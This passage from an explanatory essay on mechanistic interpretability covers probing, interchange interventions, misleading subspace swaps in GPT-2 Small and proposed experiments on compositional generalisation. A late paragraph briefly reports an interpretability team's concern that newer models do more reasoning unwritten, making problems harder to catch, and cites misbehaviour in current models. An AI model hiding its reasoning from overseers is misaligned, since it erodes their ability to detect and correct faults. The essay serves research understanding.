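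Low scores can rule out a "linear world model", in which the chosen properties account for most of the activity, but high scores cannot establish one. The representation explanation requires less, because a small share of the network's activity might represent "jump" and still be used in every command. The transfer check is more relevant because, if the network has a reusable code for "jump", a probe trained on other commands should be able to detect it in "jump twice".

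### Swapping one internal state for another

To find out whether a network uses a code, researchers have to change the code. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, store part of its activity, and use it to replace the corresponding part during a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If moving part of the activity from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that part matters for recalling where landmarks are.

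*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) used such swaps on systems that learn to chain arithmetic operations modulo 17. Each system makes four calls to one small language model. The first call receives a starting number, and each later call receives one operation. Each call passes a packet of learned vectors to the next.

Suppose the number is 2 and the operations are 5x + 6, 5x + 6 again, and 3x + 12. The first operation gives 16. The second gives 86, which wraps around to 1, and the third gives 15. We can replace the packet that should carry 16.

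| Replacement packet | Remaining steps | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| From another run where the value was also 16 | 16 → 1 → 15 | 15, unchanged |
| From a run where the value was 2 | 2 → 16 → 9 | 9 |

Both swaps are necessary because a system that ignored the packet would pass the first test, since its answer would stay the same, but fail the second. At one point in one of Marincat's systems, the answer stayed the same after 96.6% of same-value swaps but changed as predicted after only 1.7% of different-value swaps.

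Systems in which each call could read only its own instruction had a median accuracy of 100% on held-out combinations of operations. Systems in which every call could read all the instructions had medians between 8% and 15%, against 6% for guessing. Marincat examined 18 of the restricted systems, and all of them passed both kinds of swap every time. In the six unrestricted systems that had no labels marking each call's own instruction, the median pass rates were 45% for same-value swaps and 10% for the other kind. All these swaps used questions that the system had originally answered correctly, so the unrestricted systems often reached the right answer in a way that did not depend simply on the intermediate number.

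Marincat cautions that the swaps do not show that the packets made the restricted systems generalise, partly because the swaps covered only questions the systems could already answer. They also do not show that 16 has a single code, because two quite different packets could both stand for 16 if the next call could handle either. The design also made the result more likely, since a restricted call could learn about earlier steps only from its packet. An ordinary transformer can pass information between steps by many routes.

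### Changes that work for the wrong reason

A layer's activity usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often swap only the activity along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, h_B is the activity during run B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activity extends along v in runs A and B, the new activity is

h_new = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v.

Makelov and colleagues show that such a swap can change the answer exactly as predicted without acting on the mechanism the network uses. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns the number it receives. For an input x, the hidden activity is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

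Suppose we run this network on 1 and swap in activity from a run on 5. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along a direction that combines the first two units equally changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Because the first unit differs between the two runs, this swap also moves the second unit to a value it never normally takes. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its number in the first two units.

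In such a small network, the distinction is partly a matter of description, because rotating the hidden layer's axes would swap the misleading direction and the genuine one. This is harder to argue for a large model, where the rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched for directions that seemed to encode the order of the two names, and measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect later computation and measured again.

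| Where the direction lies | Reduction in preference | After removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a feedforward block | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| In the residual stream, the main channel between layers | 140.7% | 127.5% |

A figure above 100% means that, on average, the model came to score the wrong name higher than the right one. Most of the effect in the feedforward block depended on activity that normally has no influence on the output. Swapping the entire block slightly increased the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

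The problem is most serious when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output, as Makelov and colleagues did here. The edits to SCAN commands by Soulos and colleagues are less prone to it, because they fitted their vectors to the network's own code. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a component's importance, because Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that other components of a large model can take over when one is disabled.

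### One experiment that combines these tests

MLC's small languages would suit a combined experiment because researchers control all the training data and know the correct grammar of every episode.

Researchers could first vary how much of the task space training covers. For example, they could hold out 20 of 100 arrangements of function words for the test and train separate groups of networks on 10, 20, 40 and 80 of the others. The number of episodes and the frequency of each rule would be the same for every group, so only the variety of arrangements would change. A network with general operations may need some minimum variety to learn them, but should then handle all 20 held-out arrangements about equally well. A network that relies on familiar arrangements should improve most on the held-out arrangements that resemble its training data.

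A test could also vary the number of words. Vegner and colleagues expect the amount of data a systematic learner needs to grow in proportion to the number of concepts, and the amount an unsystematic learner needs to grow much faster. Ten function words can fill three places in 1,000 ways, and 20 can fill them in 8,000. If doubling the words doubles the training needed, the network is probably learning the words and how to combine them. If doubling them multiplies the training needed by eight, the network is probably learning combinations one by one. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which the training time for a new concept grew exponentially with the number of properties in which it differed from familiar ones.

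Next, the test episodes should demonstrate new pairings of familiar components and new forms of rule equally often. When Willkomm and colleagues did this, the network succeeded on the new pairings and failed on most of the new forms, but the examples of a "new" pairing looked just like familiar ones. If answers could contain up to 16 colours instead of eight, researchers could train a network to apply a seven-colour pattern only to single words, and then demonstrate the pattern with two-word phrases, so that the examples themselves would look new.

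Researchers would also ask each nested question whole and in parts. If a network can pass the result of one operation to another, and its errors on the two are independent, then

P(whole) ≈ P(inner part) × P(outer part).

If a network is 98% accurate on each of two parts, it should be about 96% accurate on the whole. Researchers should run this test on networks of different depths, because a shallow transformer may have too few layers to complete all the steps, and Willkomm and colleagues compared depths only on ordinary questions.

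Researchers could look for internal components using only familiar questions, then move those components unchanged into held-out combinations. If they searched on the held-out questions instead, they might find a direction that produces the desired answer but isn't part of the network's mechanism.

This could be done with the question "a f b g c f d" from the two-rule test. Its inner part gives BLUE GREEN RED, and the last f should put PINK in front. If researchers can find the activity that carries an inner result in familiar questions, they can insert the activity for GREEN RED BLUE into the held-out question, and the answer should become PINK GREEN RED BLUE. If a network fails on the whole question but succeeds once it receives the correct inner result, its outer operation works and the fault lies in computing or passing on that result.

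Each swap would need a same-value control and a random change of the same size. Researchers should also remove any part of a direction that can't affect the output and check that the effect remains.

To address Goodale and Mascarenhas's question about guarantees, researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with many networks, because a training method can produce a general solution without guaranteeing one. In Marincat's study, when irrelevant text replaced the other calls' instructions, only seven of 12 systems generalised fully. These systems formed six pairs with identical starting values, and in three of the pairs the two systems ended up with different kinds of performance after seeing the training data in different orders.

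| Test | Representation explanation | Task-distribution explanation | Ambiguous outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more arrangements | Accuracy becomes high on all held-out arrangements | Accuracy stays higher on arrangements close to training | Accuracy becomes high everywhere, but every test item now has a close neighbour in training |
| Show new pairings and new rule forms equally often | Both succeed, if the network's operations are general enough | New pairings succeed more often than new forms | Both fail, perhaps because there are too few examples |
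| Ask parts and wholes | Accuracy on wholes is close to the product for the parts | Wholes fail when their arrangement is unfamiliar | Wholes fail in shallow networks and succeed in deeper ones |
| Move a component into held-out combinations | The answer changes as the rule predicts | The swap works mainly in familiar combinations | The effect is partial, or disappears with the disconnected part |

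Comparing new pairings with new rule forms is the least decisive of these tests. A symbolic program written for functions with one or two arguments would also fail on a function with three. A network that fails on a new form may therefore still have rules, but only for a narrow grammar.

Success in deeper networks would be ambiguous because the extra layers could supply the missing steps or let the network learn more patterns. Moving an inner result from one input's computation into another's would help to decide between these explanations. If this changes the answer correctly in arrangements far from the training data, the extra layers probably carry out a general operation.

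The tests could also disagree. If wholes fail but swaps of single words work, the network probably has reusable codes for words but no operation that can combine them freely, which falls between the two explanations. If all the behavioural tests succeed but researchers can find no reusable component, the search may have missed one, or the network may succeed without reusable parts. To show that it succeeds without them, researchers would have to find the mechanism that produces the correct answers instead.

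### How feasible is a recovered grammar?

Recovering a whole grammar is much harder than moving one component. Researchers would have to identify the internal states for every symbol and rule in an episode, show how the network applies them, and predict answers it has not yet given, including wrong ones. These predictions should also be more accurate than those from a rival account in which the network fills in the closest demonstrated pattern. The circuit that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri traced covers only a single function application in a small transformer.

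A network may also have no coherent structure to recover. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but had learned nonexistent connections between streets. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.

Two of the best-known groups that study the internals of large models have moved away from seeking complete accounts of how those models work. One is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which changed direction in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment.

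Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, by dividing the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes the change partly to present safety needs. The team is concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch by reading what they write. It also has more cases of misbehaviour in current models to investigate. These reasons don't settle whether a complete account of a network's mechanisms is possible.

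Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the earlier pessimism came from the image model InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

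Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers may be able to study a network's neurons without first disentangling them. They would still have to find out how the neurons work together, because knowing that a neuron responds to "twice" does not explain how the network applies "twice" to a phrase whose meaning it has just computed.

Tests are more likely to separate the two explanations in small networks trained on artificial languages. MLC's transformer is tiny by current standards, and researchers know what to look for. Russin and colleagues think successful networks will probably match symbolic theories only in some respects. In that case, the most useful result might be a partial grammar, with a list of the constructions for which it doesn't predict the network's answers.
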